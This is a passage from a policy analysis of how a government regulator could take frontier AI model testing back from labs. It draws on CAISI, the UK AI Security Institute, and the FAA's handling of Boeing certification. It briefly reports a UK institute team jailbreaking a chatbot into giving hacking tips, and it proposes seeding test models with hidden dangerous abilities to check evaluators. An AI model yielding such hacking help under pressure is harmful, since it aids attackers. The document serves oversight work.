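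Higher pay can help a regulator hire testers and keep them. A raise that cut staff losses from 15% to 10% would shorten the recovery from six years to four. Giving 100 testers an extra $50,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is little for a government but half the yearly allocation of the US testing centre. A regulator can't realistically compete with labs on pay alone. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. But some people will accept less money to do this work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a computer scientist who chose the UK's AI Security Institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

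Secondments, in which staff join from another employer for a fixed period, help more quickly. If the unit always had ten secondees, it would pass 100 after four years. If each secondee stayed two years, it would need five new ones a year. But secondees take their experience with them when they leave, so the regulator should have them train permanent staff and write tests that others can run.

### Building a unit for the first time

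A regulator that once did the testing itself can rehire former staff and reuse old methods, and some of its managers still know what a good test looks like. Headcount doesn't measure these advantages. Aviation regulators had them when they began delegating certification to manufacturers.

Most AI regulators have never tested a frontier model, so for them "taking back" the testing means building a test unit for the first time. In the example, this takes nine years instead of six. The real difference is probably larger, because the first recruits have nobody to learn from and the managers may not know who to hire.

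The UK has shown that a government can hire much faster. It set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and according to the institute's website in March 2026, it had over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If 15% left each year, growing from nothing to 100 in three years would take about 39 hires a year, nearly twice the rate in the example. The institute says its structure lets it "operate like a startup" inside government. Its success also suggests that some of a lab's capacity can move to a regulator, because some of the lab's people will join if they are offered good work, though the lab's tools and internal records stay behind.

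### What public testers had in 2026

The UK institute is one of the largest public testers, with roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star, though the institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff. One of its teams broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The government has since renamed it, and NIST's official page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main contact for testing, working through voluntary agreements. According to Fortune (2026), CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

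It did this with little money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, from $10 million in congressional funding and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. It says the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, which would put CAISI at roughly 30 people. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK budget. The two ratios differ mainly because of the loan, and both imply that the UK spends $80 million to $90 million a year.

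CAISI has also been unstable. The White House removed its new leader, Collin Burns, in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026). In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

It is less clear whether CAISI also stopped testing. Dean Ball, the policy writer who proposed "private governance", wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June that staff had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's Mythos model. He wrote that they could not even communicate with other agencies. But a Wall Street Journal report from the same month, carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, found that CAISI was still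 evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Two sources told Transformer that testing had continued. Khanna's letter also cites a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that CAISI and the UK institute published in July. So the halt to publishing was not total, and any halt to testing was probably brief.

Meanwhile the government gave similar work to other agencies. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, according to a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff. In October the White House was planning to take three of CAISI's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to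 White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Three people would be about a tenth of a staff of 30.

A regulator can therefore lose capacity much faster through a political decision than through resignations. The officials who move might still test models. The Associated Press reports that some people expect closer ties with the White House to bring the centre more money. Others fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings.

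The European AI Office is harder to compare. In May 2024, the European Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only one of its five units was for AI safety. The Office also promotes AI research and industry, so the number of staff who can test a frontier model must be far below 140.

### How many testers are enough

Stein and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of employees on staffing at regulators of other industries. They counted the auditing staff at the US regulators in their case studies and scaled each number to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year, the estimated size of the US industry in 2024. For example, a regulator with 400 auditing staff overseeing a $50 billion industry would count as having 200. They assumed that AI would need about as many auditing staff, after this scaling, as industries with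 similar criticality and market concentration.

The estimate of hundreds of testers applies if AI is about as critical as nuclear power or aviation, which is near the top of the range the researchers gave it. Scaling by industry revenue is the weakest step, as they partly acknowledge. If revenue doubled but the same few labs released the same number of models, the estimate would double even though the testers' work would be much the same.

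A rough check on staffing is to count the people each test needs. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on one threat can take up to a dozen people. Testing two models at once for four threats each would then take up to 96 people, not counting managers, security auditors and people to write new tests. By this measure, the UK institute has close to the minimum staff for a regulator that does its own dangerous-capability tests. A CAISI with 30 staff could cover only two threats on one model at a time.

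IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, about what the UK institute already receives, to do the work the administration's AI plan assigned to it. A House discussion draft would authorise $100 million. But a procedural rule stopped lawmakers from adding more than $20 million to a separate bill, according to Transformer.

### When the deadline passes before the test is finished

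A legal testing requirement can lack force if the regulator has too few testers. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and it would have a fixed deadline. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, "developers should be permitted to deploy without penalty".

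In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Suppose the deadline is one month, and each evaluation takes 48 testers the whole month. A unit of 50 could evaluate only one model at a time. If two labs submitted models in the same week, one could release its model without an evaluation. If the unit shrank to 40, it could not finish even one evaluation in time. A hiring freeze would weaken the law without any vote to change it.

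OpenAI's proposal deals with part of this problem. It would make evaluations mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI more money and freedom to hire. But if CAISI later lost that capacity, the deadline rule would still let developers release models that CAISI had not finished evaluating.

A deadline is reasonable because an understaffed agency could otherwise hold up a safe model indefinitely. Ball writes that a lab recovers much of a model's cost in the few months after release, so every week of delay is expensive. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. During the extension, the lab could supply the model to a small group of customers under close monitoring. This would give labs a reason to want a well-staffed regulator.

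Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic made a stronger one that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Such a system would probably need even more testers, because a lab whose model was blocked would have a strong incentive to challenge the evidence.

### Ways to keep a minimum

The simplest protection is a law that requires the regulator to do a fixed share of the testing itself. If all the required tests took 300 full-time people, a 10% share would give 30 testers regular practice. The law should measure the share in working hours, because a regulator could meet a target for the number of tests by rerunning quick benchmarks. It should also require the regulator to carry out each difficult kind of test at least once a year. This minimum is meant to preserve skill, so it may differ from the amount of re-testing that the sampling formula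 requires to catch errors.

Exchanging staff would keep the regulator's knowledge up to date. OpenAI's proposal includes temporary "tours of duty" in government for people from industry. Khan thinks a revolving door is almost unavoidable, since hardly anyone outside the labs has the necessary experience, but notes that the proposal has no safeguards against conflicts of interest. Staff on loan from a lab should not test that lab's models or those of its rivals. Since there are about five frontier labs, this would exclude them from most of the important tests, so they would be more useful teaching and building tools. Staff on loan from universities and other agencies would have fewer conflicts. Stein and colleagues also suggest a reserve of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance so the regulator could call on them quickly.

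The regulator needs computers that a developer cannot watch or switch off. Hatheway reports that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. But testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so Khan expects scarce experts and secure facilities for classified work to cost more than the computing. A regulator could rent machines for ordinary tests, but it should use publicly owned machines for the most sensitive ones, because some cloud companies also build frontier models or invest in the labs that do. In the US, the Department of Energy already has supercomputers and national security expertise that CAISI could use.

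Requiring labs to hand over their test tools would follow Williamson's reasoning about who should own specific assets. For each major model, the lab would give the regulator its tasks, harness, scoring code and instructions. Once a year the regulator's staff would use them to repeat an old test without help from the lab. If they could not get the tools to work, they would find out before they needed them in an emergency. The regulator should also keep its own harness in case the lab's is faulty.

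None of these measures would last long if officials could easily cancel them. The bill with the $20 million limit would also write CAISI's current duties into law. Transformer argues that this would protect CAISI from a hostile administration and might help it attract staff. A law could go further and require the regulator to tell the legislature every year how many testers it has and which tests it can no longer run. Officials could still let testing capacity decline, but the legislature would know about it.

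### Whether this wastes effort

Labs and taxpayers could object that a public tester repeats work that others have already done well. A regulator that employs 30 people to redo a tenth of the testing pays for results that will usually match the lab's. It also takes those people from a very small field, where they might otherwise be finding new dangers, and the retesting may delay a release.

The objection is strong for standard benchmarks. Rerunning them costs little, but staff learn almost nothing from it, so the regulator needs to do only enough to keep labs honest. Countries can also share the work. The US and UK centres have agreed to exchange research and test results, and a small country might reasonably rely on them. But that would also be delegation, and an ally can stop sharing, just as CAISI had to stop publishing most of its assessments.

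The objection is much weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities, because two teams rarely do exactly the same work. They try different tools and ideas, and one may draw out an ability that the other missed. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found.

Using licensed private assessors, the main alternative, also takes money and expert time. Governments use private assessors to check, for example, the security of cloud services, where there are too many companies for officials to examine. Khan points out that with about five frontier labs, government testing could be quicker to set up than a licensed private market, and more independent. Khan would accept a mix of the two if the number of models grows.

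## How the FAA took certification back from Boeing and returned it

A regulator that still has its own inspectors can step in when it stops trusting a company to check itself. In November 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped letting Boeing sign off on finished 737 MAX jets, and it did not fully return the job until July 2026. The FAA took back only the last inspection before delivery, although it had lost trust in Boeing because of a failure years earlier in the approval of the plane's design.

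### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

A new airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build to that design repeatedly. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished plane matches the design and is safe to fly.

The FAA is responsible for all three, but under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) a manufacturer's own employees do much of the work on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, these employees review designs, observe tests, inspect aircraft, decide what to do about parts that do not match the design, and issue airworthiness certificates.

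The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. It used to approve individual engineers, who reported directly to it. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) scheme, which it created in 2005 and fully introduced by 2009, it authorises the company, and the company selects the members of its ODA unit. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires that, from 2022, the FAA approve new members.

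The scheme was meant to let the FAA delegate well-understood, low-risk items and concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. But in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to FAA data in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

A unit member who finds a fault may delay a delivery that the rest of the company is waiting for. FAA policy therefore says that members must have enough authority and time to work without pressure from colleagues. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of unit members said they had experienced "undue pressure".

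Since September 2022 the FAA has required companies to report allegations of such pressure. The company investigates first, and the FAA then accepts or rejects its conclusions. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT OIG, 2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing at first took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. From June 2023 Boeing reported allegations within seven days but left out details the FAA needed to judge whether Boeing had investigated properly.

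The FAA was also slow to resolve allegations of pressure. It had closed only 14 of 34, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. An employee who reported pressure could expect to wait about a year for an answer while still working for the company.

### How the FAA missed the flaw in the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

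Early in the MAX's certification, in 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or nearly nine tenths.

The FAA then did not receive important information that Boeing had. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". The FAA had assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the agency about this result. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about safety problems and raised them within the company, but no rule required them to tell the FAA.

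Boeing also made MCAS more powerful in 2016, after flight tests. According to the inspector general's 2020 timeline of the certification, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but Boeing did not send the agency certification documents describing it, and key FAA engineers were unaware of it. In a later audit, DOT OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which had let a dangerous design through.

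The FAA also had too few people to find out for itself. Its Boeing office had about 45 staff in 2019, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. They oversaw about 1,500 members of Boeing's unit, or more than 60 for each engineer, and also did their own certification work. A Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News said the agency lacked the expertise and manpower for the job.

The FAA received warnings about its oversight before it certified the MAX. In October 2015, 17 months before certification, the inspector general reported in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* that the agency's method for deciding how many staff it needed left out detailed data on each company's size, type of work and project complexity. In February 2017 three unions representing FAA staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing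 certification by 60%, and that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features.

More engineers might not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the engineers they had. The House committee found that senior managers sided with Boeing against the agency's experts over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on another Boeing jet, the 787. In a 2020 survey, 56% of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service said too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

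It is harder to say how much delegation contributed to the disaster. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, accept that delegation does not explain every problem with the MAX. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were already doing most certification work. Nobody can know whether the FAA would have caught the flaw if it had done all the work itself.

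The FAA had also approved the MAX as a new version of a plane it first certified in 1967, so the review focused on what had changed. The House committee's staff think this encouraged Boeing's engineers to treat MCAS as a small addition and neglect its effects on the rest of the plane. A separate committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary disagreed, and the experts it interviewed all said that certifying the MAX as a new plane would not have made it safer. But there is strong evidence that the FAA lacked essential information, because the inspector general and the House committee both found that it did.

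### What the FAA took back

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. It left Boeing's ODA in place and reserved only the issuing of airworthiness certificates for its own staff.

| Date | What happened | Who issued certificates afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2019 | The FAA kept all 737 MAX certificates for itself | The FAA for the MAX, Boeing for the 787 |
| 15 February 2022 | The FAA did the same for the 787, because of production defects | The FAA |
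| August 2023 | FAA officials asked to return the authority to Boeing | The FAA |
| January 2024 | A panel blew off a new MAX in flight before senior officials had approved the request | The FAA |
| 29 September 2025 | The FAA let Boeing certify some planes again | The FAA and Boeing, in alternate weeks |
| 20 July 2026 | The FAA returned the authority in full | Boeing |

This was an odd response to the MAX crashes, because an inspector issuing an airworthiness certificate checks that a plane matches its approved design, and a plane with MCAS did match. The FAA could have inspected every MAX before delivery and still certified both planes that crashed. Its condition for returning the authority also concerned production. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, the FAA said it would keep issuing the certificates itself until Boeing had "fully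 functional quality control and verification processes".

The final inspection can miss production faults too. In January 2024, a MAX about two months old lost a panel, known as a door plug, on an Alaska Airlines flight. Boeing workers in Renton, Washington, had opened the panel to repair damaged rivets, and a photograph taken after they closed it shows no retention bolts in three places. The FAA had issued every MAX certificate itself since 2019, so its own staff must have certified this plane. By the time of a final inspection, the cabin lining would normally hide the bolt locations.

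No clear public evidence shows that the FAA ever took back the design work it had delegated. Its announcements about Boeing mention only airworthiness certificates, and in May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. The 2020 Act did limit delegation for critical systems by requiring the FAA to check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding that the design complies. Such assumptions were one of the things that went wrong with MCAS. Boeing's employees can still do much of the rest of the work.

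The FAA could take over the final inspection easily because it already had inspectors and an approved design for them to compare each plane with. It also had a year to prepare before airlines could start flying new MAXs, because the MAX was grounded until November 2020. Boeing had stopped delivering 787s when the FAA took over issuing their certificates. The work was manageable even after deliveries resumed. The FAA carried out more than 900 inspections between December 2020 and August 2023, or about 28 a month.

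Taking back the design work would have been far harder. View from the Wing reports about 400 certification engineers at the FAA and 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. Only a small share of Boeing's engineers do certification work, but the FAA would still have had to replace most of Boeing's 1,500-person certification unit.

The FAA waited almost six years and eight months before fully returning the MAX certificates to Boeing, and almost four and a half years for the 787. Those periods show how long the FAA took to trust Boeing again, not the reversal time, which is how long a regulator needs before it can do the work itself.

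### The attempt to return the authority in 2023

When FAA officials asked in August 2023 to return certification to Boeing, the official who drafted the request said the quality of Boeing's planes had improved steadily. The 2024 auditors checked this against the official's own data. The average number of problems that inspectors found on a 737 had risen by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or by nearly three per plane over the whole period. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787 before the request, too few to show a trend.

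The auditors also asked what standard Boeing had to meet. The FAA said it had criteria but could not produce them. The managers behind the request did not know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of pressure on Boeing's unit members. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug blew out.

The FAA's rules required 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, and it carried out more than 300. But the final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Even if each audit had covered a different process, 300 audits would have covered less than 5% of them, and at that rate the FAA would have needed 68 years to cover them all.

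FAA inspectors mostly decided for themselves what to audit, and often picked areas they already knew. They usually gave Boeing notice and worked the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they missed tasks that Boeing did at other times. Boeing could also reschedule a task without telling them. The FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so the agency could not tell processes that had passed from ones it had never checked.

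The FAA also learned of most of Boeing's non-compliance from Boeing itself, which reported about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases over the three years. The FAA encourages self-reporting by waiving penalties when a company promptly discloses an accidental breach and fixes it.

But the FAA was poor at spotting patterns in the cases it had. Inspectors found 107 problems with inspection and testing at the 737 plant and classed only three as systemic. In another case, they found five problems in a single audit with the handling and storage of parts and called each one isolated, so Boeing did not have to look for the cause.

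Boeing required the manufacturer of each part to inspect an early example, measuring it to show that the manufacturer's process could produce the part correctly. The auditors found a complete inspection for only one of the seven sections of the 787's fuselage, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it built. Nobody at the FAA had to check whether the inspections were complete, and the FAA manager who oversaw 787 production did not know that Boeing had used sections without complete inspections.

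The auditors made 16 recommendations, including specific, measurable criteria that Boeing would have to meet before it could issue certificates again. The FAA agreed to all 16.

### Taking turns to certify planes

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) began letting Boeing issue certificates for some planes, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends in defects and check that mechanics followed the approved design. The following July the FAA (2026) announced that it would return the work to Boeing in full. It said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months.

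Alternating weeks with Boeing was a sensible way to test the company. Planes finished one week should be much like those finished the next, so a big difference in findings would suggest that one side was inspecting less carefully. Officials had also said in 2023 that they could not tell whether Boeing had reduced the pressure on its inspectors until those inspectors were doing the job again. Alternating let the FAA find out while keeping its own inspectors in practice.

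But the announcement gives no figures for how many planes each side certified or how many faults each found, and it does not describe how serious the faults were. It does not define "comparable" or specify how large a difference would have made the FAA keep the work. It also does not mention the measurable criteria that the FAA had agreed to write.

It is also unclear who recorded the findings in Boeing's weeks. If Boeing's inspectors did, similar totals could hide a real difference. Suppose the planes had 12 faults each in Boeing's weeks and 10 in the FAA's, and Boeing's inspectors found three quarters of the faults while the FAA's found nine tenths. Both would report nine faults per plane, even though the planes in Boeing's weeks had more faults and Boeing's inspectors missed more of them.

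Rare faults are a bigger problem. If one plane in 1,000 has a dangerous defect and each side certifies 200 planes, the chance that Boeing's share includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Even if Boeing's inspectors missed that defect every time, the comparison would probably not reveal it.

Boeing also knew which weeks it was certifying the planes, and that the FAA was deciding whether to trust it. Its inspectors may have been more careful than they will be in a few years, and the pressure on them may grow. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA had gradually raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 a month to 47, so during some of the comparison Boeing was building planes more slowly than it is now allowed to. The FAA could have run a stronger test by having its staff inspect, without warning, a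 random sample of the planes Boeing had just certified, as the independent technicians did with pollution audits in Gujarat.

Returning the final inspection to Boeing may still have been the right decision. The door plug accident suggests that inspectors can do more good watching planes being built than inspecting finished ones. But that benefit depends on the FAA using the freed inspectors better than it used its audits before 2024. If they choose to watch familiar tasks on weekday mornings, the FAA will have given up the final inspection and gained little from observing production.

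### What an AI regulator could learn

Final inspection matters less in AI than in aviation. Workers assemble each plane separately, so one can be missing bolts while the next is sound. Copies of an AI model are identical, and a regulator can confirm this by comparing digital fingerprints. The main dangers come from how the lab trained the model, what it lets the model do and how good the tests were. These are closer to the design work that the FAA left with Boeing. A regulator that took back only a short check before release could therefore repeat the FAA's mistake and miss a flaw that every copy shares.

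Boeing's unit members had no duty to tell the FAA what they knew, and an AI law could easily avoid this. If a lab's employees test models on a regulator's behalf, the law should require them to report serious safety problems directly to the regulator as well as to their managers. The regulator would also have to resolve complaints about pressure much faster than the FAA did, because a lab could release and replace several models in the 335 days a complaint took to resolve.

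The number of delegated tasks rose from 28 to 79 during a single project, which is another warning. Each transfer may have seemed reasonable, especially to an office with 24 engineers. A regulator could cap the share of work it delegates on any one model and require a senior official to explain publicly any decision to exceed the cap.

Labs also release new versions of older models, much as Boeing did with the 737. A regulator that tests only what the lab says has changed may not notice that an old safeguard no longer works with a new ability. The lab should have to show that the earlier test results still apply, and the regulator should repeat some of the old tests to check.

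The FAA's practice of waiving penalties for prompt, honest reports of accidental breaches is worth copying, because a lab that expects a penalty has a reason to hide its breaches. But an AI regulator would need to track repeated breaches and stop waiving penalties when the same problem returned.

Boeing and the FAA could alternate weeks because each had many similar planes to inspect. This would not work for AI, since a lab may release only a few major models a year, all different. But because models are software, the lab and the regulator can test the same one at the same time without affecting each other's results. To decide whether to return testing to a lab, the regulator could have both teams test the next three major models separately. It would publish the conditions beforehand, for example that the lab must find every dangerous ability the regulator finds and must report every failed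 run. Three models would be a small sample, so the regulator should keep repeating some tests after returning the work.

Most AI regulators could not step in as the FAA did, because they have few or no experienced testers and no approved design to compare a model with. They also lack much of the FAA's leverage. Boeing cannot deliver a plane without a certificate, so the FAA could control the pace of deliveries while it was in charge of certification. This gave it far more leverage than its fines did. In a 2015 settlement over repeated safety and quality failures, Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. By comparison, its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

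An AI regulator would need a similar power to block both a model's release and its use inside the lab. Boeing earns little from a plane it cannot deliver, but a lab can use an unreleased model itself, so it could wait much longer to release it.

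## Estimating how long it takes to take testing back

Unlike the FAA, an AI regulator that has left testing to the labs would start with little or no testing capacity of its own. The time it would need to take testing back has four parts, some of which can overlap.

| Part | What the regulator has to do | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Get the power to test and to demand access | The legislature |
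| Hiring | Recruit testers and train them | A budget, which usually comes with the law |
| Tools and access | Write tests, build a harness, set up secure computers and obtain the model | A budget for the tools, and the law or the lab's consent for access to an unreleased model |
| Proof | Show that the tests catch dangers that are really there | Staff and tools |

If the regulator hires staff and builds tools at the same time, then:

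reversal time = authority + the longer of hiring and tools + proof

Suppose the law takes six months, hiring nine, tools six and proof three. If the work on tools overlaps with the other steps, the reversal takes 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 months, compared with 24 if each step waits for the one before. The nine months for hiring come from England's Building Safety Regulator, which needed six months to recruit people and three more before their work showed in its output. The other figures are assumptions, and six months is optimistic for a law.

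In this example the regulator gains nothing by finishing its tools early, because it would still be waiting for staff. It would gain more by starting to hire before the law is final, but then it would have to guess what the law will require.

The regulator may be tempted to skip showing that its new testing unit works. One way to show it is for another team to hide dangerous abilities in test models and count how many the unit finds. A unit that catches 80% of these abilities would find 14 out of 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8^14). A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the unit catches more than 80%, at least of dangers like the hidden ones. The unit can practise on public models while it waits for access to unreleased ones.

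Governments have taken back or reorganised similar work in other industries, usually after a scandal. Three cases show how long it took and what happened to the work in the meantime.

### Building control in England after Grenfell

A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. At the time, either a local council or a private inspector checked that a building met the rules, depending on the project. According to *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), Hansard's record of a parliamentary debate, the inquiry found that the rules had often let the construction industry choose its own regulator, which created a commercial incentive to be lenient.

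Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in April 2022, almost five years after the fire. The new Building Safety Regulator became responsible for all higher-risk buildings in October 2023, according to the Fire Protection Association's *Lords committee reports BSR inquiry findings*. Higher-risk buildings are mostly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Builders need the regulator to approve the design before they start work. By law it should decide within 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one.

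In August 2025 the median approval time for a new building was 43 weeks, according to Housing Today, and the regulator approved only 39% of applications. By then it had existed for years and had nearly 400 people, including support staff. In the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), two of the regulator's officials explain what had gone wrong.

The regulator had planned its work using hundreds of untested assumptions. It received more applications than it expected, and they took longer to assess and were often poor. It rejected 40% within days because basic documents were missing, and another 30% after a full assessment. For each application, it also had to assemble a team from three or four organisations, such as the council and the fire service. This took six weeks, half the legal time limit, before anyone had looked at the design.

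Then, in early 2024, two organisations stopped providing building control, and 50 of their projects passed to the regulator by law. The regulator received none of the information they had gathered or their assessments. Some of the buildings were almost finished, so new inspectors had to start again from the original designs. They found serious faults in at least one building that its owner thought was ready to move into.

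The regulator responded by hiring. It made about 50 decisions a month in 2024 and 209 in August 2025. That month it began handling new buildings with an in-house team, which avoided the six weeks it took to assemble one. But the regulator could not solve the whole problem with money, because only 600 inspectors in the country were qualified to work on higher-risk buildings.

By November 2026 the median time for new-building applications had fallen to 20 weeks, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). The approval rate was 95%. Builders may have learned what the regulator wants, or the regulator may have become less strict; we can't tell which from these figures. Applications for repairs to the outside of existing buildings, such as replacing dangerous cladding, took a median of 32 weeks, four times the legal limit. Newer repair applications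 took 22 to 26 weeks.

The queue of new buildings also remained. In November 2025 the regulator had 183 live cases covering 39,843 homes, partly because builders had rushed to apply before a new levy began in October. In January 2026 it had 170 cases covering 37,065 homes, according to its *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (2026).

Measured from when Parliament passed the Act, the reversal had taken four and a half years by November 2026 and was still incomplete, because the regulator missed its legal deadline. It also lacked the last part of the proof, because no new building whose design it had approved had yet reached the final assessment before people move in.

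The work was held up while the regulator was short of capacity. This kept some unsafe buildings empty, but it also delayed safe ones, and some applicants waited up to a year. People already living behind dangerous cladding fared worst, because repairs needed approval too. An AI regulator that blocked every change to a model until it could test it would risk the same mistake by delaying fixes for known flaws.

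### Audit oversight in the United States after Enron

Before 2002, American accounting firms checked each other's work. Their professional association ran the peer reviews, and a board that the profession paid for oversaw them. The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after years of false accounts. Weeks later, Deloitte gave a passing peer review report to Arthur Andersen, the firm that had audited those accounts.

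The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The Act gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 270 days to confirm that the board was ready. The SEC did so on 25 April 2003, one day before the deadline, even though the board's first chairman had resigned within three weeks of his appointment.

The board was ready on paper before it had inspected anyone. American firms had until October 2003 to register. The board made limited inspections of the four largest firms that year and published the results in August 2004, about 25 months after the Act. Firms with 100 or fewer listed clients needed an inspection only once every three years, so some could wait until 2006 for their first.

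Companies still had to publish audited accounts throughout, and the same firms went on auditing them. The board temporarily adopted the profession's existing auditing standards, and peer review continued for a while. Investors therefore depended on much of the system that had just failed. The first inspections showed that this was risky, because all four firms had missed clients' mistakes in applying the same rule about short-term debt.

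The board still did much better than England's building regulator, probably because it had an easier job. It had to inspect a sample of finished audits, rather than approve each one before a company could publish its accounts. It could recruit from a large profession. The Act also let it charge listed companies a fee and set its own salaries, and in 2003 it paid ordinary board members $452,000 a year. An AI regulator could be funded the same way, but it would not have such a large pool of experienced people to recruit from.

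### Medical-device certifiers in Europe after PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French authorities took the implants off the market in March 2010. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. It did so as a *notified body*, a private firm that an EU country authorises to certify products and that the manufacturer chooses and pays.

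The EU kept private certification but made every certifier of medical devices qualify again. Under Regulation 2017/745, which took effect in stages from May 2017, national officials and EU experts jointly examine each applicant. Firms could apply from November 2017, and the first one passed in January 2019, about 20 months after the law entered into force.

Manufacturers then needed new certificates from the few firms that had qualified. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Hospitals could have run short of devices that had been in use for years.

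| Step | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules apply | May 2020 | May 2021, because of the Covid pandemic |
| Old certificates expire, for most higher-risk devices | May 2024 | December 2027 |
| Old certificates expire, for most other devices | May 2024 | December 2028 |

The EU let manufacturers keep selling many devices under their old certificates, as long as they applied for new ones in time and did not change the design significantly. This prevented shortages, but some devices will have stayed on sale for more than 11 years after the EU decided the old system was inadequate, without anyone checking them against the new rules.

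Officials did not take over testing the devices from the private firms, so this case shows how long it takes to replace delegated testers, which should be easier than taking the work back. All three cases followed scandals that put governments under pressure to act. A regulator that only suspected its AI testers were careless might move more slowly.

### How many models would appear in the meantime

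Buildings and breast implants change slowly, so an inspector who arrives two years late can still use much the same test. Frontier models change faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what language models can do. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and new leaders kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

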